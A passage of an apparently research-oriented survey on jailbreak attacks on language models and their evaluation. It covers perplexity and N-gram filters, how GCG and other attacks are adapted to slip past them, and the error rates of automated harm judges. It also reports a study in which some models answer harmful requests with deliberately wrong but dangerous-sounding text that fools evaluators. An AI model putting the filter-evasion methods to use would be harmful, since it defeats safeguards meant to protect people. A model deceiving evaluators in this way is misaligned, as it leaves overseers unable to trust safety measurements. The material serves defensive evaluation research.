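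One run on Llama-3-8B shows how a target can comply in words other than the wanted opening. The loss on that opening fell at first, and by step 17 the target's most likely response had become harmful. The loss then rose again, which would suggest the attack was getting worse, even though the responses remained harmful.

Scoring whole responses takes longer than computing the likelihood signal, because the target has to generate the responses and a judge has to score them. A step of GCG took about 1.3 seconds with the wanted opening and between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds with the judge's score, depending on the length and harmfulness of the responses.

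### Perplexity of the actual response

An attacker can also calculate the perplexity of the target's actual response, which requires only the probabilities of the tokens in that response. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) used several target models' own token probabilities to calculate the perplexity of the prompt and of the response, and compared each with StrongREJECT's scores.

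Responses with high perplexity almost always received low StrongREJECT scores. The target had assigned low probability to its own words, which usually meant that the text was incoherent or far from its normal output. StrongREJECT rates how useful a response is, so it should give garbled text a low score almost by definition. An attacker could still use this result to discard such responses without running a judge.

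The prompt's perplexity was a weaker guide. It helped predict failure only above about 100, and even then some attacks succeeded when the response was fluent. The most extreme prompts were degenerate text, such as repeated line breaks. A strange prompt may trigger a filter, but the target can still answer it clearly.

Fluency is therefore close to necessary for a successful response but far from sufficient. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses: 900 fluent refusals, 50 garbled texts and 50 real successes. Discarding everything with high perplexity would remove the garbled texts but raise the share of real successes only from 5% to 5.3%.

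## The N-gram study: perplexity of the prompt as a limit on attacks

A defender can calculate a prompt's perplexity before the target model answers, and block the prompt if it's too high. Researchers proposed this soon after GCG came out in 2023, because GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish. A perplexity limit has since become a way to test whether attacks need strange text to succeed.

### The filters of 2023

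*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and the best single threshold for separating the two groups was 997.

Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the GCG prompts. Most of these ordinary prompts were very short, whereas GCG prompts are long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. In their test set, it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which were about as predictable as ordinary text. They labelled prompts by intent, so a GCG prompt counted as an attack whether or not it had worked on a model.

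In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two perplexity filters. One scored the whole prompt. The other split it into windows of ten tokens and flagged the prompt if any window was too improbable, so a long ordinary request was less likely to mask a short, strange suffix. They set the thresholds just high enough for every plain harmful request in AdvBench to pass. Both filters caught nearly every GCG prompt on all five models.

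The team then adapted the attack by changing GCG's search so that it tried to lower the prompt's perplexity as well as the loss on the wanted opening. With a tenth of the weight on perplexity, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the attack worked about as often as sending the harmful request with no suffix. Jain and colleagues concluded that the optimizers available at the time couldn't produce a jailbreak with low perplexity.

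This encouraged the belief that a prompt couldn't be both fluent and effective against a well-trained model. PAIR's first results seemed to fit that belief, since its readable prompts did well on Vicuna but rarely worked on Llama-2-7B, where GCG had done much better.

When Jain and colleagues shortened the suffix from twenty tokens to ten, the adapted attack succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter. They reported the two rates separately, so the share of prompts that both succeeded and passed the filter could be anywhere from zero to 32%.

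### Counting pairs of tokens

Boreiko and colleagues tested the belief with a filter that doesn't use a neural network. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, and an N-gram model estimates a token's probability from how often it has followed the tokens before it. Theirs uses runs of two, called bigrams, which they counted in a trillion tokens of text. The probability of a token given the previous one is

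$$P(w_i\mid w_{i-1})=\frac{C(w_{i-1},w_i)+1}{C(w_{i-1})+V}$$

where C is the number of times the pair or the single token appears, and V is the number of different tokens in the vocabulary. Without the added 1, a pair that never appeared would have a probability of zero and an infinite perplexity.

The filter then calculates the perplexity of each window of eight tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{window}}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_i\mid w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/8}$$

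It rejects a prompt if any window exceeds 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

To see how lenient this is, suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and "onion" appears 968,000 times, which makes the denominator one million. If "soup" follows "onion" 99,999 times, its probability is 0.1. If "Tuesday" never follows "onion", its probability is one in a million. The table shows the perplexity of a window in which each pair has one of these two probabilities.

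| Unseen pairs in the window (of 8) | Perplexity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Pass |
| 1 | 42 | Pass |
| 3 | 750 | Pass |
| 5 | 13,300 | Pass |
| 6 | 56,200 | Reject |

In this example, the text would pass even if five of its eight pairs never occurred in a trillion tokens. This number varies in real prompts, because an unseen pair raises perplexity more if its first token is common. But a prompt can pass the filter without reading naturally.

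The threshold also isn't comparable to Alon and Kamfonas's 997. A bigram model predicts each token from only the one before it, so it gives most text a higher perplexity than GPT-2 does. A short window can also have a much higher perplexity than the whole prompt.

Boreiko and colleagues preferred counts partly because neural perplexity depends on the model that calculates it, so the same threshold sets different limits in studies that use different models. Counts give every target the same limit. Looking them up also takes much less compute than running a language model. They are easy to inspect too, since a researcher can find the exact bigram that pushed a prompt over the threshold and look up where it occurs. Boreiko and colleagues examined attacks this way and found that effective ones relied on rare bigrams. Some were absent from the corpus, and others were typical of Reddit or computer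 code.

The drawback is that a bigram model captures no grammar or meaning beyond adjacent tokens, so nonsense built from common pairs gets a low perplexity. This may not matter much in practice, since Boreiko and colleagues found the same attack success rate, 62%, with their filter and with one based on a neural model's perplexity.

### What the limit costs an attack

Perplexity becomes a feedback signal when an attack discards candidates above the limit and draws new ones. Boreiko and colleagues adapted existing attacks to stay within this limit and ran them on ten models. The table gives average success rates for four of the attacks. Random search keeps small changes that make a compliant opening token more probable, and AutoDAN evolves whole prompts by recombining and paraphrasing them.

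| Attack | ASR without the limit | ASR with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |

The limit lowered attack success only modestly. GCG's success rate fell by four percentage points, although the 2023 filters had caught nearly all of its prompts. PAIR's did not fall, presumably because its attacker model already writes ordinary sentences.

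Without adaptation to the filter, GCG's average success rate under it was only about 1%. (The paper gives this average as 0.09, which is the sum of the rates for the individual models.) A test that uses only unadapted attacks would therefore make the filter look like a nearly complete defence against GCG, even though an attacker who knows about the filter can recover most of the lost success.

GCG also adapted much better in the N-gram study than in Jain and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that their windowed filter was far stricter, flagging about 9% of ordinary prompts, while the N-gram filter flagged 0.1% of ordinary text. Their search also kept sacrificing progress towards a jailbreak to lower perplexity, even when the prompt was already fluent enough to pass. The N-gram study instead set a fixed perplexity limit, so the search could focus on the jailbreak as long as the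 prompt stayed within that limit.

### Looking ordinary and succeeding

The most fluent attacks in the N-gram study were not the most successful. PAIR had the lowest success rate in the table and random search had by far the highest, even when both had to stay under the same perplexity limit. This gap doesn't show that less fluent text works better, because random search uses the target's token probabilities while PAIR sees only the target's responses, and the two start from different prompts. A fairer test is to compare each attack with and without the limit. In that comparison, making an attack more fluent lowered its success rate by zero to seven percentage points.

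Yi and colleagues associate low perplexity with higher success rates because low-perplexity prompts are more likely to get past a filter. Lowering perplexity further doesn't give this advantage if there is no filter or the prompt is already well below the filter's threshold, and the model can still refuse a prompt that looks ordinary.

In an August 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy sent 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources to six open-weight models. With no added defence, four of the models refused all 100, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. A given scoring model assigns a prompt the same perplexity whichever target receives it, so perplexity can't explain these differences between models.

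Pratap and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter at five thresholds. They counted each of 600 conversations once per threshold, which gave 3,000 records, and the filter flagged none of them. Of these records, 346 were successful jailbreaks, which works out at about 69 successes among the 600 conversations. A separate check based on token ratios filtered out 803 of the other 2,654 records.

The zero is not very surprising. Pratap and colleagues defined the attacks they studied partly by their ordinary perplexity, so a perplexity filter had little chance of catching them. They also say that no threshold could work without blocking most ordinary traffic, but they didn't measure any ordinary traffic. They group PAIR with GCG as an attack that produces statistically odd text, which is hard to reconcile with PAIR's unchanged success rate under the N-gram limit.

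### Other filter tests from 2025 and 2026

Other recent tests show the same split between gibberish and readable attacks. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) used Qwen2.5-7B to score prompts from several attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, then removed the most improbable ones. Increasing the cut from 10% to 20% reduced GCG's successful prompts from 140 to 61, while AutoDAN's fell only from 420 to 419. About 40% of AutoDAN's remaining prompts succeeded at both cuts.

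Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a related problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

Machine-made suffixes that are meant to be fluent are a harder test for perplexity. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) assembled 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attacks, some of which are designed to keep perplexity low, and 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better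 than chance.

| Detector | AUROC across six models |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 0.46–0.51 |
| Perplexity of the most improbable window | 0.77–0.91 |
| Alshaalan and Rodrigues' detector | 0.82–0.91 |

The first row is at chance because the team deliberately matched the harmless prompts on that measure, so it doesn't show how the filter would do on normal traffic. The second row is more informative because it shows that windows could find a short, unusual stretch in many suffixes, even when the prompt as a whole looked ordinary.

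The new detector measures entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about the next token before reading it. It keeps a running total of how far the entropy exceeds a baseline taken from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that come before the user's message. The total never drops below zero, and the detector raises an alarm if the total gets high enough. A brief spike has little effect, but entropy that stays slightly above the baseline adds up over many tokens.

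This running total seems to matter more than the choice of entropy. On Llama-2-7B, the same method worked better when applied to the improbability of each token, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.88. The detector also lost its advantage over windowed perplexity at the standard setting when Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the thresholds without one type of attack and then tested on that type. None of these attacks had been adapted to the new detector, and the N-gram study shows how much adaptation can change the result.

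### False alarms and the case for a cheap layer

A filter is useful only if ordinary users can tolerate its mistakes. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports approximate GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for the misspelled "This film is goodd". The typo hardly affects the meaning, but it would push the sentence over Alon and Kamfonas's threshold.

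Short texts like this one are especially vulnerable. Alon and Kamfonas also found high perplexities in ordinary prompts that contained computer code, mathematics, irregular symbols or languages other than English. The Gemini report adds web addresses. The N-gram filter can have similar trouble with any language or format that is rare in its corpus, because even normal combinations of tokens will appear there seldom or never. A threshold that passes 99.9% of text overall could still reject much more than 0.1% of the messages from one group of users.

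When Jain and colleagues tested the filters on ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%. On one model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. They called losing about one in ten harmless queries untenable.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that flags 8.9% of harmless prompts would raise about 8,900 false alarms. Even if it caught every attack, only about 1% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. At the N-gram filter's rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and up to half of the flagged prompts would be attacks. That is much more manageable, but the lenient threshold that keeps false alarms low also makes it much easier for adapted attacks to pass the filter.

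Boreiko and colleagues still favour the filter as one of several layers of defence. It needs little computation, stops nearly all unadapted GCG prompts with little effect on ordinary users, and forces attackers who want to get past it to change their method. According to the Gemini report, the neural version may need no extra computation, because the model already calculates the necessary probabilities when it processes a prompt. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes an even simpler check for obfuscated prompts, which calculates the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers tend to break unfamiliar strings into many short pieces, so a low average suggests unusual text.

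False alarms also do less harm if a flag leads to something milder than a refusal. Jain and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts to other defences, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also use their detector in a riskier way, to decide which prompts the safety classifier Llama Guard needs to check. On a stream of about 17,300 prompts, 4% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to Llama Guard with no loss of overall accuracy. Windowed perplexity avoided 18%. But every attack in the stream had a machine-made suffix. Fluent jailbreaks like the ones Pratap and colleagues collected could get past the detector and never reach Llama Guard, which might have recognised the harmful request.

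## Two tests of automated judges against human labels

Perplexity can't show whether an answer is harmful, so researchers still rely on judges to decide whether an attack worked. Chao and colleagues compared judges for PAIR on 100 pairs, too few to estimate any judge's error rate precisely. Two studies from 2026 used many more human labels and reached very different conclusions. In March, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported that judges do little better than chance. In September, Mu's *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* found that the best judge agreed with people more than 90% of the time.

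### How StrongREJECT scores an answer

Both studies use StrongREJECT, a judge from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). An empty jailbreak is a response that doesn't refuse but doesn't help either. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent.

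StrongREJECT asks a language model whether the target refused, and how specific and how convincing the response is. The last two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the program rescales them to between 0 and 1. The score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers the forbidden onion soup question with "cook some onions and add liquid". A judge might give it 2 out of 5 for specificity, which becomes 0.25, and 4 out of 5 for convincingness, which becomes 0.75. The score would be 0.5.

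Because the formula averages the two ratings, a convincing tone can make up for missing content. An answer with the lowest possible specificity still gets 0.5 if it sounds completely convincing. Tan and colleagues multiplied engagement by specificity in their attack, which would give such an answer a score of zero.

The threshold therefore matters a lot. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a StrongREJECT threshold of 0.25, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* requires more than 0.5. The vague soup answer would count as a success only in the first study.

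StrongREJECT has two main versions. The rubric version sends these instructions to a general model, originally GPT-4o-mini. For the fine-tuned version, Souly and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Gemma 2B, to imitate the rubric version's scores on about 15,000 responses. They tested both versions on 1,361 responses that people had rated from 1 to 5, with the ratings again rescaled to between 0 and 1.

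| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| PAIR's judge instructions | +0.152 | 0.205 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.084 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 |

A positive bias means the judge rated responses as more harmful than people did. Refusal matching overrated harm by almost half the scale. HarmBench's classifier did nearly as well as StrongREJECT, so good agreement with people doesn't require a rubric.

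### How JADES scores an answer

Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, took the idea of a rubric further by writing a separate one for each request. Their method works like an exam marking scheme:

1. A language model splits the request into at most five sub-questions and gives each a weight. The weights add up to 1.
2. It removes sentences from the response that have nothing to do with the request, such as leftover role-play.
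3. It matches the remaining sentences to the sub-questions, without rewording them.
4. It rates each of these partial answers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

The total is the weighted sum

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i s_i$$

where w is a sub-question's weight and s is its rating. In one of the paper's examples, the three sub-questions have weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The response listed the wrong materials, gave vague steps and left out the last part, so its ratings were 0, 0.25 and 0. The total is 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125. Chu and colleagues count anything up to 0.25 as a failure, anything from 0.75 as a full success, and the rest as partial successes.

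When they report a single success rate, they count partial successes as successes. A soup recipe with a perfect list of ingredients and no cooking steps could pass if the ingredients count for more than a quarter of the score.

The marking scheme can also be wrong. Two people checked the sub-questions for 100 requests and accepted 98 sets. One rejected set came from a request to explain an election result that never happened. JADES had included a sub-question about whether the response corrected the false claim, which would have rewarded the target for not complying.

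Chu and colleagues tested JADES on JailbreakQR, a set of 400 responses that three people labelled as failed, partially successful or successful. JADES wrongly counted 2 of the 145 failures as successes and missed 4 of the 255 full or partial successes. The fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT missed no successes but wrongly counted 52 of the failures (36%) as successes.

They then used JADES to rescore published attacks on 100 requests. DSN is a variant of GCG, and LAA relies on a fixed prompt template.

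| Attack and target | JailbreakBench's judge | JADES, full or partial success | JADES, full success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSN on Llama-2 | 94% | 66% | 14% |
| LAA on Llama-2 | 90% | 49% | 6% |
| LAA on GPT-4 | 78% | 72% | 10% |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 69% | 38% | 2% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 34% | 20% | 0% |

PAIR did especially badly in the last column. Chu and colleagues explain that its attacker model often changes the original request, so the target may answer a different one.

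The figures in the last column are probably too low, though. On JailbreakQR, people rated 117 of the 255 successes (46%) as complete. JADES rated only 70 as complete, because it downgraded 48 of those 117 to partial. Its strict marking therefore partly explains the finding that most jailbreaks are only partial successes.

### Six judges on the same responses

Researchers usually test a judge on their own data and choose their own underlying model, so published accuracies are hard to compare. Mu ran six judges on the same two datasets. Five need a general language model, and Mu gave all five the same one, a version of Qwen3.8-27B modified to refuse less.

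When Chu and colleagues ran most of JADES on GPT-4.1, the model often refused to process harmful text, which limited its use as a judge. The agreement score they report implies that its verdicts matched the GPT-4o version's only about 61% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-4o-mini.

The six judges work differently. JADES and StrongREJECT build a score from parts. HarmBench uses a model trained for this task. JailbreakBench's judge gives a single overall verdict, and JailbreakRadar's checks three criteria in one prompt, one of which a response can satisfy just by expressing willingness to help. *JailMeter* first extracts the relevant parts of a response and then judges only those.

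On JailbreakQR, JADES was 92.3% accurate, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. The rubric version of StrongREJECT was 89.5% accurate, and HarmBench's classifier was 88.3% accurate. Mu counted partial successes as successes.

The second dataset, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack. It contains no outright refusals, which are easy to judge and would raise the judges' accuracy. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy and other scores that Mu reports.

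| Judge | Accuracy | False positives (of 257) | False negatives (of 73) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 10 (3.9%) | 6 | 87% |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 93.0% | 15 (5.8%) | 8 | 81% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 30 (11.7%) | 18 | 65% |

More than a third of the responses that JailbreakBench counted as successes were failures according to the human labels, despite its respectable-looking accuracy. Always answering "failure" would have been 78% accurate on this dataset. The gap between JADES and StrongREJECT is only seven responses, which could easily be chance. The gap between either of them and JailbreakBench is much more convincing.

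JADES has some advantage on JailbreakQR because the same team built both. Its lead on JailMeter-Eva is better evidence, because Huang and colleagues built that dataset along with JailMeter, and JailMeter still ranked behind JADES, StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier.

Mu's scores for JADES on JailbreakQR imply that the dataset has about 189 failures, but Chu and colleagues list 145. Mu may have used a different version of the labels or miscalculated. The JailMeter-Eva figures are consistent with that dataset's published labels, so its 3.9% false positive rate is more trustworthy than the 5.8% for JailbreakQR.

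### Judges that do little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* applies five attacks to four open-weight models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3-32B), starting from 100 HarmBench requests. Three of the attacks are PAIR, GCG and GCG-REINFORCE, the judge-guided version of GCG by Geisler and colleagues. The other two are direct prompting, which sends the plain request repeatedly, and Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request up to 10,000 times and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful.

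The paper describes PAIR as using feedback from a judge, then shortly afterwards lists it among the attacks that work without it. The first description is correct, because the judge's verdict decides when PAIR stops. PAIR is therefore not a clean baseline for measuring the effect of judge feedback.

Most of the responses were refusals, and labelling every response would have cost too much, so the team first ran the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT and had people label only responses that scored above 0.5. This produced 6,642 labels on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant harmful. The team reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

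Of the responses that StrongREJECT counted as successes, people rated 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper prints these percentages the wrong way round, but it also notes that responses become rarer as the harm rating rises, which confirms that most were harmless.

The team then tested four other judges: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. They used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On responses to direct prompts, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma 27B. Responses from small models were slightly harder to judge than those from large ones.

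Changing the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for ordinary GCG, where 0.5 is no better than chance. GCG-REINFORCE may have the lowest AUROC because it optimises for a judge's score and so finds responses that mislead other judges too, but results from one judge on one model are weak evidence for this.

The team also checked whether responses became more harmful as an attack progressed. Human ratings stayed roughly flat, and so did the judges' accuracy. However, the sample contained only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, which removed most refusals at every stage. An attack could therefore have turned many refusals into answers without changing how harmful the average flagged answer was. The result fits the earlier finding by Zhu and colleagues that a lower loss mainly meant fewer refusals.

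### Why the two studies disagree

The two tests differ mainly in which responses people labelled. Suppose that of 1,000 failed attempts, 950 are plain refusals and 50 are evasive answers that look like compliance. A judge that rejects every refusal but wrongly passes half of the evasive answers has a false positive rate of 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%. A study that labelled only the responses already flagged by a second judge would include mostly evasive answers, on which the first judge is wrong half the time.

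HarmBench's classifier, the only judge that both studies tested, shows how large this effect can be. Its accuracy was 88.3% on JailbreakQR and 45% to 58% in the two cases above. The classifier was the same, so the difference must come from the responses and labels.

Removing refusals can't be the whole explanation, because JailMeter-Eva has none either and the best judges did well on it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* filtered its sample more strictly, and the only harmless responses it kept were ones StrongREJECT had misclassified. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, a sample selected for one judge's errors will be hard for the others too.

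The version of StrongREJECT also matters. Mu tested the rubric version with a 27-billion-parameter model and found it quite accurate. The March study filtered with the fine-tuned version, which has about 2 billion parameters and counted more than a third of the failed attempts as successes in Chu and colleagues' test. The March study didn't test JADES or the rubric version, so it provides no direct evidence that those judges perform near chance.

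The studies also define success differently. In JailbreakQR, an answer has to help with the harmful request to count as a success. In the March study, the labellers rated compliance and ignored correctness, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. On its own, this more lenient rule should have produced fewer false positives, so it can't explain why the March study found so many. The effect of incomplete answers is less clear, because the March scale mentions them both at level 2, which is harmless, and at level 3, which is harmful, while JailbreakQR has a separate category for partial success. A labeller who often chose level 2 would count many partial successes as failures.

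Even the 22% precision is weaker evidence against the judge than it looks, because real successes may be rare. A judge that passes 5.8% of failures and recognises 90% of real successes would have a precision of about 22% if only 1.8% of responses were real successes. An attack that sends thousands of prompts per request could easily have a success rate that low. A low success rate can't explain the near-chance accuracy on the balanced set, because the team made half of those responses harmful, so explaining that result requires the hard cases.

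### How a loop magnifies small errors

FAR.AI's evaluator had a 2.3% false positive rate, which gives it a 37% chance of marking at least one of 20 independent failures as a success. Mu measured a 5.8% rate for JADES on JailbreakQR, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.942²⁰, or 70%.

Suppose a researcher runs such a loop on 100 requests, and the attack works on 10 of them. The judge correctly labels all 10 as successes, but it also wrongly labels at least one response as a success for about 63 of the other 90. The reported success rate would be 73% instead of 10%.

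The next table shows the chance of at least one false success on a request that the target never answers. The last column gives the false positive rate a judge would need to keep that chance at 5%.

| Prompts per request | Judge with 3.9% FPR | Judge with 5.8% FPR | FPR needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 70% | 0.26% |
| 90 | 97% | 99.5% | 0.057% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 0.0005% |

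PAIR used a budget of 90 in its first experiments, and Best-of-N had a maximum of 10,000 in the March study. Even a few thousand labelled responses would not be enough to verify an error rate of 0.0005%.

Errors are likely to cluster somewhat, because the March study found that judges' accuracy varied widely between requests. Suppose 10% of requests draw confusing answers that the judge passes 58% of the time, while the rest draw plain refusals that it never passes. The average false positive rate is still 5.8%, but 20 attempts per request would produce a false success on only about 10% of requests, compared with 70% if errors were spread evenly across requests.

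Clustering lowers the risk, but a search that optimises for the judge's score can raise it, because the judge's false positive rate may be much higher on the search's later responses than on an ordinary test set. Best-of-N doesn't learn from the judge's scores, but it produces so many responses that the judge can still wrongly mark one as a success.

This could explain why, in one of the March study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after the team corrected the rates for the judge's precision.

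### Remedies

The team corrected the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack. If the reported rate is 90% and only 20% of the successes the judge counted are real, the corrected rate is 18%.

This leaves out the successes that the judge missed. If it finds a share r of the real ones, called its recall, the full correction is

$$\text{true rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{r}$$

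With a recall of 75%, the 18% becomes 24%. The March study couldn't estimate recall, since nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had rejected.

Multiplying by precision also assumes that each request has only one flagged response. If a request has five, each with an independent 20% chance of being a real jailbreak, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If Best-of-N continues after the first flagged response, it can produce many per request, so its corrected rate may be too low.

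*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses this to propose a second remedy, which is to collect several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. At the study's overall precision of 22%, it would take 13 flagged responses to be 95% sure that at least one was a real success. That again assumes independence. If the target keeps giving the same evasive answer and the judge keeps misreading it, more copies add no evidence, so someone would still have to read a few of them.

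The third remedy is to drop requests that are hard to judge. The team ranked the 100 requests by how accurately the judges classified the responses to them and kept the top 41 as a benchmark called ReliableBench. Average accuracy rose from 57% (53% in one caption) to 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the team used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. Even 70% is poor on a balanced set. Removing the hard-to-judge requests also makes the benchmark a weaker test of subtle harms such as propaganda, which may matter just as much.

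Combining several judges could reduce false successes. If two judges each passed 5.8% of failures independently, both would pass the same failure only 0.34% of the time. Requiring both to pass an attempt would then lower the chance of at least one false success in 20 failed attempts from 70% to about 7%.

The judges in the March study did not err independently. To measure how far they agreed, the team took the share p of judges that called a response harmful and calculated

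$$S=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With four judges, this measure is 1 if all agree, about 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Their average scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

The team confirmed that the judges' errors overlapped by leaving out one judge at a time and picking the responses that all the others had misclassified. If the errors were independent, the remaining judge would have been about as accurate on these responses as on any others, but in one case its accuracy was only 17%. The team collected 971 responses that at most one judge classified correctly into a second dataset, JudgeStressTest, for testing future judges.

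The four classifiers were small and mostly trained for similar tasks, so a more varied group might do better. Franco's panel of five large models rejected most of the successes that PAIR's in-loop judge had counted. Requiring four votes out of five makes a panel stricter, but if its members tend to make the same mistakes, four votes are much weaker evidence than four independent checks. Measuring how much weaker requires human labels.

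### Answers that sound harmful but are wrong

Even if a judge agreed perfectly with human labels on whether the target complied, that wouldn't show whether the answer was useful. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks can make answers worse. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so any drop in its StrongREJECT score had to come from lower quality rather than refusals. They also rewrote harmless exam questions in the same 37 ways and gave them to GPT-4o.

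In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers. A judge that only checks for refusals would give these jailbreaks the highest scores, although their answers may be among the least useful.

StrongREJECT can detect some poor answers because they are often vague or incoherent. It is worse at detecting answers that are detailed, fluent and false. Chao and colleagues instructed their GPT-4 judge to consider accuracy, but a judge can only do that if it has the correct information.

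Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested for this weakness by starting with factually correct harmful answers and gradually replacing the facts with false ones while keeping the threatening tone. A judge that measured real danger should have lowered its score as the answers became less accurate. The researchers report that existing judges tended to rely on toxic language instead.

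They also tested models' knowledge of harmful subjects, using questions with known answers, and found that a high jailbreak success rate didn't reliably indicate such knowledge. A target and a judge can share a misconception, so that the judge accepts an answer the target invented. Mei, Liu and colleagues likewise argue in *“Not Aligned” is Not “Malicious”* that many apparent jailbreaks may be hallucinations, meaning errors that the model presents as fact.

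Chu and colleagues measured how common such errors can be. They wrote 50 harmful questions whose answers they could look up on Wikipedia, then collected 200 responses using the attacks with the highest success rates on each target. About 20% of the responses were entirely correct, 8% mixed correct and incorrect information, and 72% contained nothing correct.

JADES categorized 85% of these responses correctly. Chu and colleagues then added a step that splits a response into claims and checks each one against Wikipedia, which raised accuracy to 97%. This works well for questions with short, public answers, but it would work much less well for a long technical procedure, where the important details may not be on Wikipedia and the procedure can fail even if every claim is true. The StrongREJECT software library can similarly rate accuracy against a known correct answer, but someone has to supply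 that answer.

A model may also avoid complying by giving wrong answers. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly incorrect or harmless in practice, even when they could have refused. The tendency varied unpredictably within model families, and more capable models were better at it.

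Every tested judge that reads only the output misclassified these answers as successful jailbreaks. In an attack loop, that error would probably end the search and leave the attacker with instructions that don't work. A benchmark would record the same answer as a safety failure, so a model that protects people this way could look less safe than one that refuses. Some defences now deliberately give attackers such answers.

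Panfilov and colleagues detected the deception with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity instead of its text. Developers have access to that activity, as does anyone studying an open-weight model, but an outsider testing a hosted model does not. The outsider has to check the facts in the model's answers, which for the most dangerous requests takes an expert and may require information that nobody should publish.

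## ProAct and CMPE: defences that return misleading answers

A decoy is a harmless response that a defence generates to look like a successful jailbreak. If the attacker's judge mistakes a decoy for a success, the attack either stops with nothing useful or bases its next prompts on a false success. Decoys therefore also test how much attacks depend on their feedback.

### What a refusal tells an attacker

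A plain refusal may not show the attacker what to change, but it reliably shows that the attempt failed. The attacker can discard that attempt with almost no effort and carefully check only the few responses that remain. Soosahabi and Namsani see this as the main weakness of defences that detect and block attacks. They add that predictable refusal wording can help an attacker identify which model an application uses.

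### How ProAct writes a decoy

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, introduced a defence called ProAct. In the October 2025 version, it works like this:

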